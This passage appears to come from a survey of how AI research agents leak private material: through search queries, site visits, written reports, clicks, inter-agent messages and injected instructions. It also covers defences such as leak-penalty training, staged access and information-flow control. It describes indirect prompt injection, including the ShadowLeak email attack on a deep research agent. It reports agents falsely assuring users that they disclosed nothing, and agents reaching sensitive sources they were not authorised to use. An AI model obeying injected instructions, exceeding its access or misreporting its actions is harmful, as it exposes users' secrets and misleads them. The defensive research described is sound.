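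Both parts of the penalty contributed to the result. The share of runs that leaked was 15.1 per cent with a penalty only for direct leaks, 14.5 per cent with a penalty only for what a combination of batches revealed, and 6.5 per cent with both. The share of chains solved hardly changed with both. The estimates of P were fairly rough. Only 62.5 per cent of the query lists that the trained copy flagged were leaks by StepFun's judgement, and the copy missed about a quarter of the real leaks.

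The agent trained with the penalty sent 5.1 web queries per chain, more than before training, but worded them differently. The share that named the company fell from 42.9 to 16.8 per cent, and the share containing a percentage fell from 17.3 to 5.3 per cent. In one chain, the untrained agent searched for MediConn's announcement of its move to cloud computing, while the trained agent searched for "healthcare technology cloud migration trends 2024-2025". Both answered every question in the chain correctly, because the fact about MediConn was in the company's private files and no web search could have found it. Much of the original leakage therefore came from queries that did not help the agent.

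Gurung and colleagues repeated the training with two other small models. For OLMo-3-7B, the leakage rate rose from 25.9 to 43.9 per cent with training for success alone, but fell to 9.0 per cent with the penalty. Before training, Gemma-3-4B hardly used the web, leaked in only 0.7 per cent of runs and solved only 7.4 per cent of chains. After training with the penalty, it solved 18.9 per cent of chains and leaked in 3.7 per cent of runs, which was more than before training but less than after training for success alone. The team trained each version only once, so a repeat could give somewhat different figures.

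### Removing names from queries

A filter between the agent and the search engine can also reduce leakage, without any training. Gurung and colleagues filtered queries using software that recognises names and similar specific terms. One filter deleted the company's name and any such term that the agent had already seen in the private files. A stricter one deleted all such terms from every query.

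| Qwen3-4B | Filter | Chains solved | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Before training | Terms from private files | 48.8% | 11.6% |
| Before training | All such terms | 42.5% | 3.8% |
| Trained with leak penalty | None | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Trained with leak penalty | Terms from private files | 57.5% | 2.0% |
| Trained with leak penalty | All such terms | 52.6% | 1.1% |

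The milder filter removed two thirds of the untrained agent's leakage without reducing accuracy, which makes it attractive for anyone who cannot retrain a model, including most users of commercial agents. The stricter filter reduced success by about six points, presumably because many public facts are hard to find without a name.

In tests of agents on live websites, *SPILLage* (2026) found that removing irrelevant information from the user's request beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9 per cent.

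Neither the filter nor the training solves the problem of the Utrecht dealer chain. The agent can't find the chain's accounts without searching for the chain, and those searches can reveal the company's interest in it, which is the secret. Gurung and colleagues designed their tasks so that an agent could solve them without leaking information, but that isn't possible for some real tasks.

### A sharper observer

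StepFun wrote the private questions, supplied the labels for training and measured the result. The agent might therefore have learned what StepFun fails to detect instead of what is actually private. To test this, the team had Claude Opus 4.7, which had no part in the training, act as both observer and judge on the queries from 100 chains.

| Qwen3-4B | Leaked, by StepFun | Leaked, by Opus 4.7 | Question guessed, by StepFun | Question guessed, by Opus 4.7 |
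|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.3% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 96.3% |
| Trained for success alone | 49.7% | 75.7% | 71.0% | 99.0% |
| Trained with leak penalty | 7.3% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 75.7% |

The order of the three versions stayed the same, so the benefit of the penalty does not depend on StepFun missing leaks. But Opus found twice as many leaks as StepFun did in the version that leaked least. Most of these were partial matches, since Opus gave a fully correct private answer in 2.3 per cent of runs and a fully correct unprompted claim in 3.3 per cent. Opus both made the guesses and marked them, so its higher rates could come from better guesses or more generous marking.

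The results for the research question are more worrying, because Opus could still identify it in three quarters of the runs after the agent was trained with the penalty. The training taught the agent to hide figures and the company's name much better than the research topic, which may be what a company quietly planning an acquisition cares about most.

The two models' judgments about which runs leaked agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.51 on a separate set of 300. People checked the questions and answers in the chains, but nobody checked whether each private fact was sensitive or whether human judges would agree that it had leaked.

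### From the test to real searches

The observer in Gurung and colleagues' test sees every query from one task, in order and unmixed with others. A real search provider receives queries from many users at once, and sometimes, as with Copilot, without the employer's name. Gurung and colleagues therefore treat their setting as a stress test. It may still be too mild in one respect, because it covers only one task at a time, while a provider could collect a company's queries over months.

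The trained models had at most 7 billion parameters, which was small even in May 2026, when the paper appeared. They ran in a simple agent that answered short questions. Commercial research agents use much larger models and write long reports. They may be more careful, as Gemma 4 was, or they may leak more because they send more queries. Nobody has yet measured how often agents leak private facts through their searches in ordinary use.

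### What the list of sites reveals

Jeong and colleagues tested how much a network operator could infer about a user's question from the names of the sites that a local agent contacts, without reading its queries. They report that agents visit many sites in a short time. The research agent GPT Researcher averaged between 65 and 78 sites per question, depending on the set of questions, and the web agent AutoGen averaged 144, including advertising and tracking services.

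The observer first runs a similar agent on public questions and records which sites the agent visits for each. The observer then shows a language model five of these lists with their questions, adds the list from the person it is spying on, and asks the model to guess the question that produced that list.

Jeong and colleagues report that this recovers over 73 per cent of the prompt's functional and domain content. The figure is based on similarity ratings, not on the share of words recovered or the share of reconstructions that were right. GPT-4 reduces the real and reconstructed prompts to their goals, types of source and subjects, then rates their similarity in four respects, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent). The averages below are for 20 test prompts.

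| What GPT-4 compares | Average score |
|---|---|
| Goal, such as comparing products or booking a service | 0.77 |
| Type of source, such as travel agencies or health databases | 0.74 |
| Meaning of the subjects | 0.52 |
| Level of detail, such as "Italy" instead of "Rome and Venice" | 0.64 |

The 73 per cent figure refers to the top two rows. An observer may therefore learn that somebody is comparing medical treatments but be wrong about which ones. The researchers chose this measure because a reconstruction can expose a person's purpose without repeating their wording. In their example, a question about work visas in southern Europe is a good reconstruction of one that compares Italy's and Spain's visas for digital nomads.

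The scores depend on the test. On another set of 20 prompts, they were only 0.59 for the goal and 0.62 for the type of source. When the observer could see 2 per cent of the sites, the score for the goal was still 0.35, so even a poor reconstruction does not score zero. Most of the information came from the names of the sites, and knowing when the agent visited each one did not consistently help.

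### Personal traits

An observer who watches for longer can also build a profile of the user. Jeong and colleagues took invented people with 32 listed traits, such as age, religion and occupation, and had GPT-4o write a week of research questions for each person. The questions openly or indirectly reflected five of the person's traits. A language model then inferred as many traits as it could from the sites the agent had visited.

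It inferred up to 19 of the 32 traits with a similarity score above 0.7. For most people it inferred 12 to 14, or 6 to 10 after three sessions instead of seven. The highest average scores were for health insurance, at 0.98, and for whether the person was a military veteran, at 0.90. These two scores are less impressive if the invented people resemble the American population, because most of them would be insured and few would be veterans. An observer could then often guess both traits without seeing any traffic.

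### Why running the agent locally does not help

Running an agent on their own machine lets people keep their questions and files from an AI provider, and they often do it for this reason. But the agent still fetches web pages through the user's own connection. This exposes more to an observer near the user, who would see only a connection to the provider if the agent ran on the provider's servers.

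Using a local language model does not change this either. When Jeong and colleagues replaced GPT Researcher's OpenAI models with models that people can run themselves, the score for the goal fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, and the score for the type of source rose slightly.

The attack assumes that the user has neither a virtual private network (VPN) nor encryption for the lookups that turn site names into network addresses. A VPN hides the sites from the internet provider but not from the company that runs the VPN. Jeong and colleagues still consider VPNs and anonymity networks the only robust protection.

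### Decoys and fewer visits

The team's main defence hides the real research among decoys. For each real question, a language model generates decoy questions on related topics, and the agent researches them all at the same time. The user receives only the answer to the real question, while an observer sees the sites visited for all the questions mixed together.

| Score | No decoys | One decoy | Five decoys |
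|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Type of source | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Meaning of the subjects | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Level of detail | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Overall similarity, rated by a language model | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The paper reports that its defences reduce the attack's effectiveness by 29 per cent on average. This matches the average fall with five decoys across these scores and one other measure of textual similarity, so it describes a fall in similarity, not in the number of prompts an observer can reconstruct. One decoy achieves most of the reduction, while using five means researching six questions to answer one. Decoys also protected some personal traits better than others. The median score for traits related to work fell by 24 per cent, but the score for habits and lifestyle did not change.

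An agent can reveal less by visiting fewer sites. When it visited a tenth of the sites, a language model rated its reports about as highly as when it visited all of them, but the observer's score for inferring its goal fell from 0.77 to 0.61. The agent could also rely more on large general sites such as Wikipedia, since a visit to one reveals little about the question.

### Observers of cloud agents and websites

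When an agent runs on a provider's servers, someone watching the user's network can't see which sites it visits, but can still see patterns in the encrypted traffic between the user and the provider. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) used such patterns to work out which agent a person was using, and from that to infer personal attributes. Its method, AgentPrint, identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases the method finds.

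These attacks require access to the connection, as well as software trained separately for each agent and provider. Several providers have begun to pad their traffic and send text in larger pieces. *SkillWatermark* (2026) says these changes have defeated an earlier method of reconstructing text from encrypted packet sizes. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) warns that laboratory results may not carry over to real networks.

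A website's operator can learn about an agent's task without any access to the network. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, showed that the operator of a hostile site can infer the concepts in a user's question from the links an agent follows, with an average F1 of 0.89. Filters that look for private content in outgoing messages barely helped, because the agent never sends any. When the agent fetched a fixed number of pages regardless of its task and chose among them on its own machine, the score fell to 0.39.

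## By what other routes does private material leave an agent?

An agent can leak private material through the reports it writes, the buttons it clicks and the messages it exchanges with other agents, as well as through search queries and network traffic. Some leaks start when an outsider tricks the agent, and others when a user or provider shares or stores its work carelessly.

### Private details in the finished text

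Suppose the product manager asks for a version of the cargo-bike report that she can send to Dutch dealers. The agent works from the same notes, so it may write that the recommended price leaves a comfortable margin over the €2,900 cost of building a bike. The sentence is true and its source supports it, so it would pass a check for hallucinations, but dealers who read it would learn how far they can push the price down.

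Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure such leaks in *PrivacyLens*. They collected 493 situations in which passing on a piece of information would break a privacy norm, drawing on American privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from online survey workers. In one, John asks an agent to help him email his manager, and his calendar shows he is talking to other companies about a job. The researchers simulated each agent's work up to the last step, then had nine models write the final message. They also asked the models directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable.

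| Model | Called the sharing unacceptable when asked | Leaked when writing the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% |

GPT-4 therefore answered questions about the norm correctly almost every time, but broke the norm in about a quarter of its messages. One likely reason is that the question specifies the information and the recipient, so the model only has to make a judgement. When writing an email, the model also has to identify which of many details to withhold, while its instructions push it to be helpful. Some models leaked the information even after mentioning privacy in their reasoning.

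The direct questions were also an easy test because the right answer was always "no". A model that always gave that answer would have scored 100 per cent without understanding any norm. The leakage rates come from deliberately unfavourable cases, with vague instructions and revealing files.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks in working copies of a forum, a shop and a platform for software developers. Each task came with a chat, email or note that also contained private facts irrelevant to the task. In one example, the agent only had to approve a colleague's code, but its comment mentioned another colleague's upcoming absence. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 10 per cent for an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46 per cent for one based on GPT-4o mini.

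Agents leaked more when writing longer texts. At least one agent leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that required a forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. This suggests a greater risk of leaks from research agents, whose main output is a long text.

The same paper reports that all five models did much better when asked about privacy than when acting. However, its scores for acting are identical to the models' task success rates, apparently by mistake. If we instead use the privacy scores from the paper's main results, the gap remains for GPT-4o (92 per cent when asked and 64 per cent when acting) and GPT-4o mini (89 and 54 per cent). It almost disappears for GPT-4 Turbo, and the two Llama models did better when acting. A model's answers about privacy are therefore a poor guide to its behaviour, but they don't always make it look better than it is.

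### Leaks at work

Newer tests simulate office work. Fu and colleagues gave nine models 125 office tasks, each with four entries that the recipient needed and four sensitive ones. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Tasks with at least one leak | Sensitive entries leaked | Necessary entries passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
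| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least but passed on only about half of what the recipient needed, so it may have leaked less because it shared less information overall. Models that conveyed more of the necessary information also tended to leak more (correlation 0.40).

The agents generally leaked less to people outside the company than to colleagues, and less to subordinates than to superiors. They seem to recognise an obvious boundary, such as the one between the company and outsiders, better than a subtle one. Their mistakes included revealing the walk-away price in a negotiation, the kind of fact the cargo-bike company would want to keep from the Utrecht dealers.

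Agents can also leak private information through small text fields, such as meeting titles. *BARC-Bench* (2026) describes a manager who needs a meeting about an employee's unannounced departure. An agent can schedule the meeting correctly but mention the departure in the title, revealing it to everyone who sees the title in a shared calendar. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) notes that excessive disclosure is often concentrated in support tickets, notifications, shared notes and handovers between teams.

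A joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea found similar problems (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). Three agents did 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund, with no attacker involved. None of the agents was both fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. The institutes also recorded how often an agent failed before it reached the risky step, because an agent that fails to send an email, for example, can't leak anything in it.

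### Secrets that no single record contains

An agent can reveal a secret that appears in none of its files. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that prepares an expense report for the user's manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant bill, and the calendar shows a lunch at the same time. The contact list identifies the other guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the user has searched the web for whether non-compete clauses are valid. The agent combines these facts and tells the manager that the user may be looking for a new job.

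This is also the mosaic effect, but the agent, rather than an observer, combines the pieces. A filter that searches the report for copied private text would find nothing, because the agent's conclusion is new.

The team built TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 synthetic cases of this kind. In each case, a sensitive conclusion can be drawn only by combining two or more tool results. The agent needs those results for its task, but not the conclusion. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks on average, and stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 per cent.

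The leakage rate rose from 78.7 per cent when the secret depended on two results to 93.4 per cent when it depended on five, so spreading a secret across more records did not protect it. When four of the models could reason before answering, their average leakage rate fell from 89.4 to 81.4 per cent. In 11 per cent of these runs, the secret appeared in the visible reasoning but not in the answer, so a product that displays or stores the reasoning could still expose it.

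The design explains part of these very high rates. Every result the agent needs contains a piece of the secret, so it cannot do the task without collecting all the pieces. The measure also considers only what the answer contains, regardless of whether its reader is entitled to know it. If only the employee had read the expense report, the same sentence would have been unnecessary but hardly a breach of privacy.

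The pieces of a private fact can also be spread across different agents. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), one agent knows customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. An outsider who asks each agent a harmless question can learn that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he is probably worried about his heart.

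The researchers built 119 scenarios with harmful and harmless versions. In the harmful versions, agents kept the secret completely safe 31.1 per cent of the time when running on Qwen3-32B, 34.1 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5 per cent on GPT-5. The attacker received a correct plan in advance, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

The low success rates for Qwen and Gemini may make these agents seem more discreet than they are. With Qwen, the questioner learned at least part of the secret in 68.9 per cent of the harmful versions and got the right answer in the same share of the harmless ones. With Gemini, both figures were 65.9 per cent. If the agents had recognised the danger, they should have answered the harmless questions more often than the harmful ones. Many secrets may have stayed safe only because the exchange failed for other reasons.

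### Typing and clicking on websites

A website can record what an agent clicks as well as what it types. *SPILLage* tested agents that shopped on the live Amazon and eBay sites for invented people. Each request mixed facts that mattered for the purchase, such as diabetes for someone buying glucose test strips, with facts that didn't, such as a recent divorce. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a product labelled "Divorce Party".

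The team ran 180 tasks with two agent programs and three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs. The table shows how often agents based on GPT-4o directly revealed an irrelevant fact in 90 tasks on each site.

| Agent and site | By typing | By clicking or scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use on Amazon | 182 | 905 |
| AutoGen on Amazon | 4 | 223 |
| Browser-Use on eBay | 58 | 28 |
| AutoGen on eBay | 46 | 342 |

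According to the paper's summary, agents reveal five times as much through their behaviour as through text. That ratio fits Browser-Use on Amazon, but on eBay the same program revealed more through typing than through behaviour. Still, a filter on typed text would have missed most of the disclosures in three of the four rows.

These figures count each disclosure separately, even if several reveal the same fact, so an agent that clicks on three revealing products adds three to the total. Some of the irrelevant facts were also harmless, such as a preference for Bluetooth. In a small test with 13 of the invented people, the team told the agent not to use irrelevant information. Disclosures per 100 actions rose from 59 to 86, perhaps because the warning drew the model's attention to those facts.

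*AgentTell* (2026) studied what browser agents disclose through their behaviour, and found that they often leaked personal attributes and account settings but rarely revealed which services a user has accounts with. In 88.1 per cent of the sessions that involved a health provider, the agent entered the details manually, which let it finish the task without revealing the user's relationship with the provider.

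### Agents that share tools and files

In larger systems, several agents divide the work, and each should see only what its role requires. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep to those limits. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and to other agents. The paper's benchmark, HarnessAudit, contains 210 simulated tasks in eight fields, including finance and healthcare. Each task has rules for which tools and records an agent may use and what it may share with other agents. The team checked the log of the whole run, since an agent can give a correct answer after opening a file it was not allowed to read.

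| What the score covers (1 = no violations) | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools agents use | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Which files and records they open | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| What they tell each other | – | 0.58 |
| Whom they contact | – | 0.84 |

The agents mostly contacted colleagues they were allowed to contact, but told them too much. The scores weight violations by severity, so 0.58 does not mean that 42 per cent of messages leaked something.

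The team also compared ten combinations of model and harness, and all ten were weakest on access to files and records. In the open harness OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.17 there and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.71, although Opus completed more of the work. The agents could not see the audit rules during the runs, so in some violations they may have crossed a boundary that nobody had explained to them.

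Leaks between agents may never show up in the final report. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) points out that sensitive data can pass through messages between agents, shared memory and the inputs to tools, while most audits inspect only the final output. If the agent that reads the cargo-bike company's acquisition notes sends them to the agent that writes the market summary, the summary may not reveal them. But the notes are now in the second agent's records, which different people may be able to read.

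### Instructions from strangers

A language model receives its user's request and the pages it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts are instructions to follow. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction to send out private data in a web page or email, and the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Unlike false information on a page, which distorts the agent's report, an injected instruction changes the agent's actions.

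The attack requires an agent that can read private material, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. A research agent connected to a mailbox and the web meets all three conditions.

In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed a flaw of this kind, which it named ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's deep research agent. If a user had connected a Gmail account and asked the agent to research the inbox, a single email from an attacker could make the agent send personal information to an outsider without the user clicking anything. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's own network could not detect the leak. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings.

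Fixing one flaw does not remove the underlying weakness. In HarnessAudit's tests with instructions hidden in tool results, all ten combinations scored between 0.17 and 0.24 out of 1 for stability. They were more stable when the tests involved vague requests or technical faults.

*GapLeak* (2026) describes a leak that happens in two stages. When agents lacked information for their task, they turned to more sensitive sources that they could reach but had no authority to use. Manipulated guidance on a website then led them to disclose what they had gathered. Telling the agents to use only what the task required reduced the disclosures but did not stop them, and it made the agents less successful at their tasks.

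### Shared links and stored conversations

Private material can also leak after the agent has finished. Chat services store conversations and let users share them through public links. In 2025, ChatGPT offered an option that allowed search engines to list a shared conversation. OpenAI withdrew it that summer after thousands of conversations, some very personal, appeared in Google's results. A few weeks later, Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users had pressed a share button without being warned that search engines could find the link.

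Other leaks happen without any action by the user. In March 2023, a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and a later fault sent whole prompts to Google.

None of these incidents shows an agent misjudging what to disclose. The following table separates the causes.

| Leak | Main cause |
|---|---|
| The dealers' report gives the cost of building a bike | The agent, which chose what to include |
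| The agent reads acquisition notes to answer a question about prices | The user, who connected the whole folder, and the agent, which opened the notes |
| A shared conversation appears in Google | The user, who shared it, and the provider, which let search engines list it |
| Users see the titles of strangers' conversations | The provider |
| An email makes the agent send out private data | The attacker, with the help of a weakness in the provider's product |

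### How often do agents leak in ordinary use?

Every task in these tests puts a secret within the agent's reach, so the results show how often an agent leaks when it has something to leak, not how often it leaks in ordinary use. GPT-4o leaked in 36 per cent of the *AgentDAM* tasks. If one everyday task in 20 exposed an agent to a comparable secret, the same leak rate would produce leaks in about 2 per cent of all tasks. If half of them did, the figure would be 18 per cent. An agent that reads a worker's whole mailbox may be closer to the second case, but nobody knows the true share. Qiao and colleagues state that their benchmark does not estimate real-world prevalence.

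Disclosed flaws and incidents provide a different kind of evidence. ShadowLeak shows that a commercial research agent could leak a mailbox, but not that anyone lost data that way. The Grok figure counts real conversations, but it includes every one Google listed, whether or not it contained anything private.

Leaks are harder to count than invented references, which stay in published papers where anyone can check them. The person who receives leaked information may not report it. For example, a dealer who learns the cost of building a bike has no reason to tell the manufacturer about the leak. The agent's own account is not reliable either. According to *AgentTell*, in 34.5 per cent of 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent's final message assured the user that it had disclosed no personal details or account information.

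The providers' records of real runs could give a better estimate. But an outside researcher would have to read users' private files to judge what leaked, which would be another disclosure.

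## Can an agent be made both accurate and discreet?

An agent checks a claim on the web by sending a query about it, so checking private material can expose that material. If the cargo-bike company's notes say that the Utrecht dealer chain made a profit last year, a search is the most direct way to confirm this, but it can reveal the company's interest in the chain. Without the search, an error in the notes may end up in the report.

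Many claims don't cause this problem. The agent can check its company's sales in internal files, and a search for the size of the Dutch market reveals little beyond the topic. The conflict arises when a claim combines private and public facts.

### How strict is the conflict?

An agent can check more and leak less, because leakage depends on how queries are worded as well as how many are sent. The agent that Gurung and colleagues trained with a leak penalty sent more queries than the untrained one but leaked far less, because it worded them differently. It answered 66.3 per cent of the web questions correctly, nearly matching the 66.8 per cent of the agent trained for success alone, which sent far more queries.

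Another way to hide a private fact is to ask a broader question and narrow the answer locally. In the Lee's Market example, the agent searched for the year in which Instagram's share of content was 15 per cent. It could have asked for the share in every year and picked out the right year itself. The bike company could download the accounts of every bike dealer in the Netherlands, and the provider would learn only that somebody is interested in bike dealers. The agent has to read more this way, and the method works only if such a collection exists.

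The order in which an agent works also matters, because a query cannot contain a private fact that the agent has not yet read. Gurung and colleagues took their private files from DRBench, an earlier set of company research tasks, and noticed that its questions rarely required an agent to know private facts before searching the web. One question is how Lee's Market can use an American food safety regulation to win customers' trust. An agent can research the regulation and the company separately, then combine the results.

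### Public research first, private files afterwards

OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep Research*, recommends running the agent in two stages. In the first, the agent searches the web without access to private files. In the second, the developer turns web search off and connects the files. Once the model can read a secret, it can no longer put that secret in a search query, even if a web page has tricked it into trying.

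Private data can still leak through a link in the finished report. The data can be hidden in the link's address, which the website's owner receives when somebody clicks on it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to screen links before anyone opens them.

Staged access works badly when a private fact determines what to search for. The agent can still answer the question about subsidies by collecting all of them in the first stage and comparing them with the €2,900 cost of a bike in the second. But it won't look up the dealer chain, because the name appears only in the private files. It also can't investigate doubts that arise in the second stage. A person could approve a few follow-up searches, but this would take time and expose some private information.

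If an agent needs both sources at once, the guide suggests using a second language model to inspect each outgoing request and block leaks. In OpenAI's example, this monitor sees one request at a time, so it would probably miss a secret spread over several queries. Developers cannot require human approval before the agent reads connected private sources. OpenAI argues that such approval adds little because these steps only read data, but reading a secret makes a later leak possible.

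ChatGPT also has an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting disables deep research and limits web browsing to saved copies of pages, which may be out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that no live requests then leave the company's network. Users who turn it on lose the research agent, and OpenAI still does not guarantee that nothing will leak.

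Other designs keep the secret on the user's side and send out a less revealing version. In *SplitAgent* (2026), an agent inside the company reads the private data and passes only sanitised summaries to a cloud agent. *Need to Know* (2026) describes a model that removes sensitive details from a query if the task doesn't need them. *PromptPET* (2026) removes, generalises, replaces or adds noise to details, and reports 3.3 times as much privacy per unit of lost usefulness as earlier methods. None of these can hide the dealer chain's name in a search that depends on it.

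### Labels that follow the data

With information-flow control, software outside the language model decides what information may leave the system. Each file has a label that lists its permitted readers, and text that draws on several files may go only to people who are permitted to read all of them. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read the cost sheet, and Ben, Carla and Dirk may read the dealer notes, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A search engine is on neither list, so the software blocks any search query that carries either label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind from Microsoft.

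Software cannot determine precisely which parts of a language model's input affected its output, so it has to treat all of them as if they did. Once the agent has read the cost sheet, all its later text carries the sheet's label, and the software blocks even a harmless search for Dutch traffic rules. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that such cautious rules can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks.

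FIDES reduces label creep by storing a private result under a name that the main model can pass to another tool without seeing the contents. If the agent needs to know something about the result, a separate model without tools reads it and gives an answer of a restricted type, such as yes or no. A company might allow such an answer to influence a search because it reveals so little, but eleven yes-or-no answers can together identify any whole number from 2,000 to 4,000, since 2¹¹ = 2,048. That could reveal the cost of a bike to the nearest euro.

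Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack. Under those rules, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent when run with GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with OpenAI's o1. With the rules off, its extra components made it perform 6.3 per cent worse than the basic agent.

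FIDES blocks the direct transfer of private data, but an observer may still learn something from the tools the agent uses and their order. Preventing this would essentially require banning all outside actions after the agent has read a secret. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive as a general rule, although OpenAI's two-stage design imposes much the same restriction.

Dividing the work between agents can also limit label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how labels spread through groups of agents. Fewer steps carried a private label when more agents shared the work, or when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. However, if every agent can contact every other, the number of connections to monitor rises from 10 with 5 agents to 190 with 20. Even the best arrangement did not prevent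 label creep, so the paper concludes that systems also need a controlled way to remove labels. The simulation used no language models, so it doesn't measure how many real tasks would fail.

These rules need not make an agent much less useful. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks everything a personal assistant writes or shares. Between 0 and 3.3 per cent of private items leaked, and the assistant scored 72.4 per cent for usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. But the attackers were people trying to talk the assistant into revealing secrets, whereas a research agent can leak them through its own searches.

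### Citations restricted to retrieved text

Some safeguards against fabrication require no new queries. The software can number every passage the agent retrieves, allow the model to cite only those numbers, and insert the web addresses itself, so the model cannot invent or miscopy an address. FIDES can use the same technique to ensure that a model names only stored results that exist. By contrast, the link-checking tool that Rao and colleagues released has to contact each address.

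The model can still cite a passage that doesn't support its sentence. A separate checker can catch this by comparing the sentence with the passage, again using only saved text. Both safeguards have trouble with conclusions that no single passage contains, so the software needs a way to cite several passages together or mark a sentence as the agent's own inference. Neither safeguard can detect a false source. Verification prompts can help, but they make the agent search again.

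### DeepFact: checking claims against the wider literature

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing claims with their cited sources is not enough, because some claims have no citation and a source may be outdated, disputed or chosen selectively. Its checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches Google for relevant documents and summarises them. It then looks for details that the summaries left out and searches again if it needs more evidence. This method conflicts most with confidentiality, because it sends out new queries about each claim.

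To test the checker, the team needed claims with reliable labels, but experts' labels were less reliable than expected. The team recruited PhD-level specialists to judge claims in AI reports on questions from their own fields. Among these claims it hid 143 test items with known answers, of which 120 contained planted errors and 23 were true. The experts judged only 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8 per cent).

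Anyone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84 per cent, so the experts' main fault was accepting false claims. They made 56 mistakes, at most 23 of them on true claims, so they missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, even though they knew there were hidden tests and had to pass them to be paid in full.

The experts did much better when they reviewed an AI checker's verdicts and reasons after giving their own. In the first of three rounds, the AI was right on 104 of the hidden claims. Experts who had been wrong accepted its correct verdict in 32 of 40 cases, and experts who had been right rejected its wrong verdict in 19 of 23. They ended the round with 115 correct answers, more than either they or the AI had alone. After the third round, with stronger AI checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9 per cent. Part of this gain may come from looking at the same claims repeatedly.

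The table shows how well several AI checkers judged all 621 test claims. They used GPT-4.1 except where noted.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE, the best of four older fact-checkers | 58.5% | Negligible |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | Not given |

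About 59 per cent of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted everything would have done as well as FIRE. The results for DeepFact-Eval may overstate its accuracy, because the experts revised their labels after seeing its verdicts. On two older test sets, it agreed with the existing labels on 82 to 85 per cent of claims. Judging by the published figures, the version that costs $1.16 per claim still accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported claims. Using it to check a report with 300 claims would cost about $350.

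### Detecting invented references

A narrower check covers only whether a cited work exists and whether its details are correct. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts each reference from a paper, searches the web and scholarly databases, and compares the title, authors and other details with what it finds. They tested it on 467 faulty and 2,889 genuine references from real manuscripts.

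| Checker | Faulty references missed | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.8% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.6% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 27.6% | 47.0% |

On a separate set with artificially altered references, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references, so good results on clean test data may not carry over to real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues also found that general-purpose models did not reliably search even when told to.

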